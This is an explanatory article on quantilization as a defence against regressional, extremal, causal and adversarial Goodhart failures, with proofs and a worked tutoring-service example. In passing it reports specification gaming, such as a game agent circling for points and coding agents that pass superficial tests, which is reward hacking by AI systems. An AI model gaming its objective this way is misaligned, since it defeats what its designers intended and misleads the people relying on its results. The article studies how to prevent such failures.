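# Which kinds of Goodhart failure quantilization protects against

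## What are a quantilizer and the four Goodhart effects?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control. Later writers applied the idea well beyond economics. In artificial intelligence, the term now commonly refers to the failures that occur when a system optimises a numerical score that only approximates what its designers want.

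A quantilizer is one proposed remedy. It picks at random among the high-scoring actions that a trusted source, such as a competent person, might have taken, rather than always taking the action with the highest score. Whether this helps depends on why the score and the goal diverge. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, sorted the ways this can happen into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

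### Goals, proxies and a tutoring service

Suppose a tutoring service wants to choose a lesson plan that will help a student learn. It cannot observe learning in advance, so it uses a program to predict the exam score each plan would produce, then ranks the plans by predicted score. Learning is the *goal*, V, which the designer wants but the system cannot measure directly. The predicted score is the *proxy*, U, which the system uses in place of the goal to rank its actions.

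To compare the two, put learning on the exam's own scale, so that V(a) is the mark the student's real understanding would merit after plan a. If the program predicts 90 for a plan that leaves the student with understanding worth 70, the plan has a *hidden cost* of 20. In general,

c(a) = max(0, U(a) − V(a)).

The hidden cost is never below zero. A plan that turns out better than its prediction simply has none.

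A quantilizer also uses a *base distribution*, γ, which is a probability distribution over actions. The designers trust actions drawn from γ to do little harm on average. For the tutoring service, γ covers the plans that its teachers might propose, each weighted by how likely a teacher is to propose it. Drawing a plan from γ and ignoring the predictions is called *imitation*. A *maximiser* ignores γ and takes whatever action has the highest U.

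### The sampling procedure

A quantilizer sits between these two rules. It needs one extra number, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and works in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by the proxy U.
2. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the probability in γ, and discard the rest.
3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

The second step goes by the total probability of the actions, not how many there are. A plan that half the teachers would propose makes up half of the distribution, however many rarer plans there are. The following example uses four plans with invented figures and sets q to 0.2.

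| Lesson plan | Predicted score U | Imitation (γ) | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly mock exam with feedback | 82 | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| One-to-one sessions on weak topics | 78 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Past papers in class | 74 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Reading the textbook through | 65 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The top two plans account for 15% of γ. The quantilizer keeps 20%, so it takes the remaining 5% from the past-papers plan and drops the rest of that plan's share. Dividing the kept shares by 0.2 makes them sum to one. The average predicted score is 69.4 under imitation, 78 under the quantilizer and 82 under the maximiser.

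The quantilizer chooses one-to-one sessions twice as often as the mock exam, although the mock exam scores higher, because once plans have made the cut, only their probability under γ matters. No plan becomes more than five times as likely as it was under γ. This is an instance of the *probability cap*, which holds for every q. A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the same rule as a formula. An action above the cut-off gets probability γ(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the boundary gets the remaining probability.

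When q is 1, the quantilizer keeps every action and so imitates the teacher. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions to which γ gives some probability. However small q becomes, it never chooses an action that no teacher would propose.

In practice nobody can write down a trusted γ. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests training a generative model on what people do and using its output as the base distribution. The simplest way to apply the proxy is *best-of-N*: draw N samples from the model and keep the one with the highest U. This only loosely resembles a quantilizer with q near 1/N, because best-of-N favours the very top of the ranking and has no sharp cut-off. The entry *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

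### The problem it was meant to solve

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in 2015 and wrote it up for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference on artificial intelligence. Theorists commonly model an ideal agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Taylor worried that the utility function might leave out something the operators care about. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is assigned to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash in the process. A more powerful agent can find more of these unintended ways to achieve its goal.

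Simple systems already do this on a small scale. Carey recalls a learning program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It circled repeatedly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. Carey's separate post *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes Taylor's rule as a countermeasure to both specification gaming and Goodhart's law.

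The older answer to excessive maximisation was *satisficing*, or accepting any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. An obvious objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser and let it decide, because that is an excellent way to clear the threshold. MIRI argues that quantilizing can avoid this problem. Under a sensible γ, handing the decision to a maximiser is very unlikely, so a quantilizer will seldom do it, even where the expected utility would be high. But this protection depends on γ. If the teachers in the example routinely outsourced their planning to an optimising program, the quantilizer would do so too.

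### The four effects

Garrabrant's original post was informal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each effect a small model and split several further. The tutoring service can suffer from all four effects.

**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the simple model the proxy is the goal plus random error, U = V + X. A plan with a very high prediction probably is a good plan, but it has probably also had a lucky error, so its real value will tend to fall short of its prediction. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, the size of the shortfall follows from their variances:

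E[V | U = u] = m + (u − m) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where m is the average value of a plan. When the prediction errors vary as much as the plans themselves do, the fraction is one half, and a plan that the program puts 10 points above average delivers 5 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the effects and the one that nobody can avoid, because every inexact measure has it. The service would still do better with highly ranked plans than with poorly ranked ones.

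**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the relation between proxy and goal is different at extreme proxy values than in ordinary cases. The program learned from students who worked between one and four hours a day, and those who worked longer tended to get higher marks. It therefore predicts very high marks for a plan of sixteen hours a day, which is far outside that range and would leave the student exhausted.

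There are two versions of this. One is *model insufficiency*: the program fitted a straight line to a relation that was curved all along, and the curve was too slight to notice between one and four hours. The other is a *change in regime*, where the program learned the right relation for the ordinary range and a different one takes over beyond it. The model for the second version is a rule with a break in it:

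V = U + x when U ≤ a, and V = U + y when U > a,

with y far below x in the harmful case. An instrument for measuring wind shows the same thing. Past the speed that its makers designed it for, it may read too low, and the link between measured wind and storm damage shifts. Sixteen hours of study could belong to either version, and data from one to four hours may not be enough to settle which.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when acting to raise the proxy breaks or bypasses the causal link that tied it to the goal. Exam scores are normally informative about learning because learning raises them, but a plan that leaks the exam answers raises scores without any learning. In the simplest model, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*, someone sets the proxy U directly to a chosen value, and U is then unrelated to the goal V. Their example is a teacher who alters the grades. *Specification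 gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) gives a similar example of a student who copies another's homework to get the reward for it.

This effect arises when someone intervenes, whereas regressional and extremal Goodhart arise when someone merely selects among cases that already exist. It requires no mistake about the facts, since the program can be right that leaked answers will raise the score. The service could also act on something between learning and the score, such as how calm the student feels on the day, or on a shared cause. For example, two test results may be correlated partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill in everyone, the remaining differences in results come from other sources, so one result becomes a poorer guide to the other, even though the students may be better off.

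**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when other agents with different goals exploit the optimisation of the proxy. For example, publishers learn how the tutoring service ranks plans, then write plans to rank first, with their own workbooks on every page.

This model adds a publisher whose goal, W, is its sales. The service still ranks plans by U = V + X, where X is the program's error. The publisher promotes plans for which the product W · X is large. Across all possible plans this does little for sales, because the product is also large when W and X are both strongly negative. But the service's ranking discards those plans, since a strongly negative X lowers U. Among the plans that remain, a large error goes with large sales, so the publisher gains from the program's error without changing the program. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from the *cobra effect*, in which the one who sets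 the measure also pays others to raise it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British offered a bounty on dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Overlaps and disputed borders

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the four effects often occur together. A publisher that submits the sixteen-hour plan because it knows the program has never seen one is an adversary using an extremal failure. The label can also depend on whose decision we are studying. If a teacher alters grades to raise a measure the teacher chose, the failure is causal. It is adversarial from the school's point of view if the teacher alters them because the school pays by results.

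*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a published criticism, argues that the regressional effect is not an instance of Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that stop being good once they become targets. Height, for example, is an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, so choosing by height will not find the best player. But if a seven-foot player is still better on average than a slightly shorter one, height is as good a guide at the top as it is in the middle. On this view, the regressional effect only shows that nobody optimises perfectly with an imperfect measure. The critic also finds the adversarial category too broad, and notes that it refers to agents while the others rest mainly on statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four categories never overlap or that they cover every case. David Manheim replied that the 2018 paper already concedes that the adversarial category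 needs more work. Manheim later took the view that every failure with several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The objection about regressional Goodhart seems right about the wording of the law, but it does not make the effect harmless, and the line between noise and real collapse is less clear than the basketball case suggests. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts cases by what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy grows without limit, rather than by mechanism. In the *benign* case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to nothing among the selected cases, yet the goal still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum. A proxy equal to the goal plus an error can be benign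 or strong, depending on how often huge errors occur and whether they coincide with poor outcomes.

Usage of the terms has also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the categories to coding agents, defines a regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is an agent that keeps making code faster until nobody can maintain it, which fits Garrabrant's definition of an extremal failure better. It classes tests that run the code without checking its logic as extremal, although they also look like metric manipulation, which is a causal failure.

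## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of imitation, even if nobody knows which actions carry the cost. This bound follows from the probability cap.

### From the cap to the cost bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that a quantilizer takes action a. The cap is then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

This bound follows directly from the sampling procedure for every action except the one on the boundary. Carey proves the boundary case by noting that the boundary action and all the actions ranked above it have a total probability of at least q under γ. Dividing each of their probabilities by q would therefore give a total of at least one. The quantilizer gives the boundary action only enough probability to bring the total to exactly one, so that probability is at most γ(a)/q.

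Now give each action a cost c(a) that is never below zero, and write E_Q and E_γ for averages under the quantilizer and under imitation. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The middle step of the proof replaces each Q(a) with its upper bound, γ(a)/q. If any action had a negative cost, this replacement could lower the sum, and the proof would fail. According to MIRI, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times the expected cost.

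The guarantee covers any cost that is never negative, including the hidden cost max(0, U − V) and harms that nobody has thought of. Suppose the tutoring service's weekly mock exam has a hidden cost of 20 marks and the other three plans have none. Teachers propose the mock exam 5% of the time, so imitation loses 1 mark on average. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses it 25% of the time and loses 5 marks on average, five times as much. If reading the textbook had the hidden cost instead, the quantilizer would lose nothing, because it never chooses that plan. The factor 1/q is therefore a worst case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes it as the case where all the overestimation falls on the best-ranked fraction.

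### Why no other rule does better

Imitation obeys the cost bound too, so the bound alone is no reason to quantilize instead. Taylor also proved that, among all rules that obey the bound for every non-negative cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

The proof first shows that any such rule must obey the cap. Let P be the rule and a* any action. Consider a cost that is 1 for a* and 0 for every other action. Its average is P(a*) under P and γ(a*) under γ, so the cost bound becomes P(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q. Since a* could be any action, the cap holds for every action, so P must assign probability zero to any action that γ never produces.

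Quantilization achieves the highest expected U that the cap permits. If a rule gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its cap, moving a little probability to the higher-scoring action raises expected U without breaking the cap. The best rule therefore fills actions to their caps, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probability runs out, which happens after a share q of γ. This is the quantilizer's rule, except that ties between actions with equal scores can be broken in any way.

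The result depends on considering every non-negative cost, so designers who know something about the actual cost can do better by using that knowledge. For example, if the service's designers know that plans with more than eight hours of study a day are harmful, they should exclude those plans. Quantilization is the best rule for designers who trust γ and know nothing else about the cost.

### Why a quantilizer has to sample

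A rule that always takes the same action a gives it probability 1, which is 1/γ(a) times its probability under γ. If that action causes all the hidden harm, the rule's expected harm is 1/γ(a) times that of imitation. For the mock exam, this factor is 20. But real lesson plans differ in thousands of details, so a teacher might produce one exact plan with a probability of one in a billion, which makes the factor a billion. Where actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, every exact action has probability zero, so there is no limit on the harm.

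Carey notes that the same problem affects common compromises between imitation and maximising. One such compromise adds a bonus to U for actions that are likely under γ, then takes the action with the highest total. The bonus favours ordinary actions, but the rule still picks a single action, which may carry all the hidden cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 spreads its choice over a fifth of γ's probability, however finely the service divides its plans.

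The worst-case bound covers hidden harms placed where they hurt most, but in practice nobody is placing them. If the designers knew the statistical distribution of the proxy's errors, they could calculate which point in the ranking has the best expected V and always take an action there, without randomizing. But small mistakes about the distribution, especially about how often huge errors occur, can move that point a long way. There is also some reason to expect overestimated actions at the top of the ranking, because an overestimate can put an action there. The forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* says that the worst-case bound is usually loose, but should become tighter as q approaches zero and selection favours overestimates more strongly.

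### An answer to Goodhart's law

In 2016 Taylor restated the cost bound as an answer to Goodhart's law. Suppose that the proxy misses the goal by at most k on average under γ, counting errors in both directions:

E_γ[|U − V|] ≤ k.

Then the quantilizer's expected value on the goal satisfies

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

This follows from treating |U − V| as the cost. It is never negative, so its average under the quantilizer is at most k/q. V is always at least U − |U − V|, so averaging both sides gives the result.

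This version can guide the choice of q. A smaller q raises the expected proxy score, but it also raises the deduction k/q. For the four lesson plans, the best q depends on how accurate the predictions are.

| Average error k | Best q | Expected U | Deduction k/q | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 82 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 79.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 76 | 2.5 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 69.4 | 5 | 64.4 |

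If the predictions have an average error of a tenth of a mark, the service can safely choose the mock exam every time, but if the average error is 5 marks, it should ignore the predictions and imitate its teachers.

Taylor showed that some quantilizer always has the best guarantee of this kind. For any other rule, the worst case puts all the error on the action whose probability the rule multiplies most relative to γ, so the rule loses k times that multiple. A quantilizer with 1/q equal to that multiple loses no more, and by the optimality result its expected U is at least as high. Taylor's version also allows doing nothing, which is the right choice when even the best quantilizer's guarantee is worse than inaction.

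*soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests finding k by measurement. For example, the service could draw 200 plans from γ, try them out, carefully examine what the students understood, and compare the results with the predictions. A standard statistical inequality then gives an upper limit on the average error that holds with high probability, but it requires some limit on how large a single error can be. A plan that comes up once in a million draws and has an error of a million adds 1 to k, and a trial of 200 plans would almost certainly miss it.

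*Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty. It describes first choosing the largest acceptable expected overestimate, r, and then setting q = k/r. It warns that raising r will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

### Other assumptions about the error

Other kinds of knowledge about the error lead to different rules. If the designers have a model that assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, they can measure how improbable the true values are under that model, on average under γ. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* finds that the best rule given a limit on this average improbability is often a quantilizer, but sometimes also discards the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are noisiest.

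Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have started from correlation instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r under a base policy, which plays the part of γ. If the proxy gain and the true gain over that policy are both measured in standard deviations, its theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r,

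where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a single decision by a quantilizer with a clean cut-off, χ² equals 1/q − 1. The penalty therefore grows roughly with the square root of 1/q, more slowly than Taylor's k/q, because the assumption limits the spread of the errors as well as their average size.

The guarantee still requires a high correlation. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. By the formula, the correlation must then exceed about 0.81 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to be certain to do better than imitation.

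*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains policies against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Its policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's in all five environments tested. But the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be where the base policy never goes, so the guarantee covers only policies that stay where the base policy goes, which a quantilizer does automatically.

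### The chance of taking a bad action

Sometimes the important question is how often a quantilizer will do something of a particular bad kind, such as choosing a plan that leaks the exam. Let p be the total probability of such actions under γ, and give each of them a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. The average cost is then just the probability of a bad action, so the cost bound gives

probability of a bad action ≤ min(1, p/q).

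If bad actions have total probability p under the base distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of that distribution chooses a bad action with probability at most min(p/q, 1). The bound is capped at 1 because no probability can exceed 1. The quantilizer reaches the bound when all the bad actions rank at the top. If p is smaller than q, it keeps all of them and chooses one with probability p/q. If p is at least q, it keeps only bad actions, so it chooses one with probability 1.

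Suppose teachers would leak the exam in 1% of cases, and that leaking beats every honest plan on predicted score. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 leaks it 5% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always does. If the leaking plans ranked at the bottom instead, neither quantilizer would ever leak it. *Embedded Agency* compares a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, even if the picker can't vouch for any particular one. Quantilizing shrinks the heap, and in the worst case the rotten apple stays in. These probabilities apply to a single decision, and the risk can build up over many.

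### When hidden gains conceal hidden losses

Taylor's condition counts every error, whichever direction it goes. Carey starts from a weaker condition. Call V − U the *hidden reward* of an action, which is positive when the action turns out better than the proxy predicts. Carey requires only that its average under γ is not too low:

E_γ[V − U] ≥ −k.

The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will make up for it in the demonstrations. However, the demonstrations make up for it only on net, so large gains on some actions can hide large losses on others.

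If no action has a hidden reward above some ceiling b, the quantilizer still has a guarantee:

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − (k + (1 − q)·b)/q.

When b is zero, this reduces to the k/q result. Otherwise the extra term can be large. Suppose q = 0.2, k = 1, and a plan can beat its prediction by up to 10 marks. The 80% of γ that the quantilizer discards could then contribute an average gain of 8 marks across γ. The plans it keeps could contribute an average loss of 9 marks across γ and still leave the net figure at −1. Averaged over only the kept plans, that loss is 9/0.2 = 45 marks. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore falls from 73 to 33, below the 68.4 that imitation guarantees.

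The guarantee fails if hidden gains have no upper limit. Suppose reading the textbook is worth 5 marks more than predicted, and one-to-one sessions are worth 30 marks less. Teachers propose the textbook 60% of the time and the sessions 10% of the time, so the average gain and loss are both 3 marks and cancel out. Carey's condition therefore holds with k = 0. But the quantilizer with q = 0.2 never chooses the textbook and chooses the sessions half the time. Its expected V is 63, compared with 69.4 for imitation. If the scale has no upper or lower limit, multiplying both errors by a thousand would make the loss a thousand times larger without changing k. Carey proves that every rule except imitation can fail this way, because any other rule must take some action more often than γ does and another less often.

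Carey also considers the opposite case, where hidden gains have no limit but no action has a hidden cost above some amount d. A maximiser then guarantees the highest available U minus d, and imitation guarantees E_γ[U] − k. No rule can guarantee more than the better of these two, so there is no theoretical reason to quantilize in this setting. Carey's theorem is worded as if every rule fell below both figures, but the proof supports only the weaker claim made here, because it shows that a rule's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two.

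Taylor's absolute-error condition avoids the problem because a gain cannot cancel a loss. In the textbook example, the average absolute error is 3 + 3 = 6 marks, so the service would know the predictions were unreliable. The guaranteed minimum for q = 0.2 is then 78 − 6/0.2 = 48, and the true figure of 63 is above it.

Taylor's condition is stricter than it needs to be, since a plan that does better than predicted does no harm. It is enough to limit the average shortfall, E_γ[max(0, U − V)]. That average is 3 marks here, so the guarantee becomes 78 − 15 = 63, which is exactly right. Gains of any size are harmless as long as they aren't subtracted from the losses.

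The average hidden cost still has to be finite, and small enough for the guarantee to be useful. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* said the guarantee relies on an upper limit to the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn replied that useful limits may not exist. The guarantee only needs a limit on the average, since an action with a very high hidden cost adds little to the average if it is rare enough. But Jermyn's doubt also applies to averages, and is most serious for ordinary actions that have very large good and bad effects.

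### Three tests for each Goodhart effect

These results turn a question about Goodhart's law into three more specific ones, which apply to each of the four effects.

The average cost of an error under γ must be small compared with q times the loss that the designers can accept, because the quantilizer can multiply that average by up to 1/q. An error can fail this test if it is common in ordinary actions, or if it is rare but severe enough.

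The proof uses the same cost function c on both sides of the inequality. If putting the quantilizer in charge changes what an action costs, the bound still holds for the new costs, but the designers measured the old ones. For example, a plan that was harmless when a teacher happened to propose it may become harmful once publishers know that a program is looking for it.

The γ in use may not match the γ that the designers trusted. A model used in place of the teachers may assign the wrong probabilities to rare actions. Suppose teachers would propose a dangerous plan once in a million times, but the model proposes it once in a thousand. With q = 0.01, the highest possible chance of choosing the plan rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A check of a few hundred samples would probably miss the error, because the two probabilities differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

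In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found a related weakness in penalising a system for departing from a model of a trusted policy. They showed in theory that if the model is a Bayesian predictor of that policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. Unlike the penalty, a quantilizer's cap limits each action separately, but it still permits the wrong actions if it is set relative to the wrong distribution.

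The first test matters most for regressional Goodhart. Prediction errors occur in ordinary plans, so the service can measure them there and see whether the deduction k/q cancels the benefit of selecting. The first test also matters for extremal Goodhart, but there the service needs to know how often a teacher would propose something like sixteen hours of study a day and how much harm it would do. A case of causal Goodhart can pass the first test if teachers hardly ever leak exams, and still fail the second if acting on the predictions changes what they measure. A case of adversarial Goodhart can fail the second test when publishers respond to the ranking, and the third when they can insert their own plans into the data that γ comes from.

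## Does it help against regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is noisy?

When noise is the only problem, Garrabrant advises taking the action with the highest proxy value, even though its true value will probably be lower than its proxy value. If that is right, quantilizing loses value without any benefit. The advice is sound for ordinary, bell-shaped noise, but it can be badly wrong when a few errors are enormous, and in that case a quantilizer does help.

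### Ordinary noise

Suppose the tutoring service has thousands of plans, all equally likely under γ. Suppose also that V, measured in standard deviations above the average plan, and the program's error X are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The predicted score is again U = V + X. Because V and X have the same variance, a plan's expected value given its score is half that score.

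The top fraction q of a normal distribution averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cut-off and φ is the normal density. U has a standard deviation of √2, so

E_Q[V] = φ(z)/(q√2).

| Rule | Average U | Average V | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
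| Best of 1,000 plans | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overestimate grows exactly as fast as V does. A service that switches from the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans to a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will overestimate its plan by less, but its students will learn less, because the plan's actual value falls from 2.29 to 1.24 as its proxy score falls from 4.58 to 2.48.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) has a similar result for a softened version of best-of-N. When errors are normally distributed, the overestimate of ordinary best-of-N grows without limit as N rises. The softened version's overestimate levels off, but so does how often its answers outscore the base model's.

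The cost bound is very loose here. Under imitation the average hidden cost is 0.40, so the bound for q = 0.1 is 3.99, but the actual gap between U and V is 1.24. The bound covers the worst case, in which every overestimate is at the top of the ranking. With random noise, many of the overestimates fall on poor plans, which stay below the cut-off.

Because of this looseness, a service that knew only the average hidden cost would choose a q of about 0.4, which gives the best guarantee, 0.37. Its actual V would be 0.68, less than a third of what the best of 1,000 plans delivers.

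### Correcting the estimate instead

The service can remove the disappointment without changing which plan it picks. If it halves every score, the predictions become right on average and the ranking stays the same. The top-scoring plan of 1,000 now has a predicted value of 2.29, which matches what it delivers on average.

This requires knowing how noisy the program is. If the service doesn't know, it can choose plans with one program and estimate their value with a second program whose errors are independent of the first's. The second program played no part in the choice, so the plans weren't selected for its errors. Machine-learning researchers hold back test data for the same reason. The service could instead average the two programs' scores before choosing, which would raise the V of the top-scoring of 1,000 plans from 2.29 to 2.65 but leave no independent measure to check the result.

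A team at the research programme AI Safety Camp worked out the general version in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). An agent with correct beliefs about the error should take the action with the highest expected V given its proxy score. That estimate of V is right on average even for the chosen action, and no other rule does better. But the team doubted that a real agent could have such beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, the estimate is just another proxy, and maximising it brings Goodhart's law back.

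### A few enormous errors

Suppose the program now scores 99% of 10,000 plans perfectly. For the other 1%, a bug adds an error drawn uniformly between 100 and 10,000, independently of the plan's quality. V still follows a standard normal distribution.

| Fraction kept | Share of kept plans with the bug | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.62 |
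| 0.05 | 20% | 1.72 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

The 100 plans with the bug outrank all the others but are no better than random plans, so a maximiser gains nothing, and neither does a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps those 100 plans and the next 900, which have an average V of 1.80. It picks one of the 900 nine times in ten, so its average V is 1.62.

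The cost bound is exact in this example. The average hidden cost under γ is 50.5, so the ceiling for q = 0.1 is 505, and the quantilizer's hidden cost is also 505 because it keeps every overestimated plan. But the guarantee on V is the difference between two large numbers, 506.62 and 505. If the service estimated the average hidden cost at 51 instead of 50.5, its guarantee would fall from 1.62 to about −3.4. A trial of 200 plans could not measure the average that precisely, because it would include only two plans with the bug on average, and none about 13% of the time.

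Knowing about the bug would help far more than quantilizing. The service could discard every action that scored above 100 and choose the highest-scoring one left, for an average V of about 3.85. The AI Safety Camp team found a less obvious pattern when the program was more reliable for some actions than for others. They gave each action a normal error with its own standard deviation, drawn from an exponential distribution. Expected V was highest at fairly ordinary scores and fell back towards the average at very high ones. When they combined three sources of error with different means, expected V rose and fell several times as the score increased. A quantilizer has only one cut-off, so it can't skip a range of scores with low expected V in the middle of the ranking.

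Selection does at least as well as imitation in both of the service's examples, and this holds whenever the noise is independent of V. A better plan needs less luck to pass any given cut-off, so the plans that pass are at least as good on average as the plans overall, though the noise can leave them no better.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution, which has a light tail, fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. Under a *power law* in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

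In *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain that with light tails, a very high V + X most likely comes from both parts being fairly high. With heavy tails, one part usually accounts for nearly all of the total, and if X has the heavier tail, that part is almost always X.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several cases in which the error is independent of the goal. They studied the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks, so their results apply directly to quantilizers.

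| Goal | Error | Effect of keeping a smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | V keeps rising, and its correlation with U fades very slowly |
| Bounded | Exponential | V rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | V rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

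The correlation can turn negative because a power-law error that exceeds some level exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. A poor plan needs a larger error than a good plan to reach the cut-off, so a poor plan that reaches it overshoots by more on average. The highest scores among the kept plans therefore tend to belong to the worse ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, although Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definition requires V to fall to its minimum, and in the bounded case it falls only to its average.

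El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9 this is roughly the top half, and for 0.99 it is the top 14%. This limit seems too cautious as a general rule. In the example with normal noise, the correlation is 0.71, so under the formula the service should keep everything, yet selecting the top 1% raises V by 1.88. In one of their cases with two power laws, the harmful effect appeared only at around the top one in four million.

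*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, NeurIPS 2024) proves limits for very strong selection. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of the selected actions falls back to the overall average as the cut-off rises, which the paper calls *catastrophic Goodhart*. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, average V grows without limit. A quantilizer with a very small q is as vulnerable to catastrophic Goodhart as any other selection rule. It is protected only if q stays well above the share of actions with huge errors.

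### When the error depends on the goal

These results are fragile without independence. Kwa and colleagues consider a normal V with a normal error that applies only to actions within one standard deviation of the average, while all the others have perfectly accurate scores. This proxy looks better than one with the same noise everywhere, but selection on it does much worse. Very high scores now come almost entirely from mediocre actions with lucky errors, so V stops improving. (They put the limit of average V at 0. It is in fact 1, because the actions nearest the edge of the noisy range need the least luck.)

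Selection can also do harm when the error depends on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur where V is low, and V falls towards its minimum as selection increases. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thickest where V is lowest. As the kept fraction shrinks, average V falls without limit.

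A quantilizer with a fixed q is still protected in that case. The average size of the errors can't exceed their standard deviation, ε, so the quantilizer's average V is at most ε/q below its average proxy score.

Such errors are plausible when a system affects what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose test measure underestimated how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

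### KL penalties and the probability cap

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. If P is the trained policy and γ is the base model, this is

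KL = Σ P(a)·log(P(a)/γ(a)).

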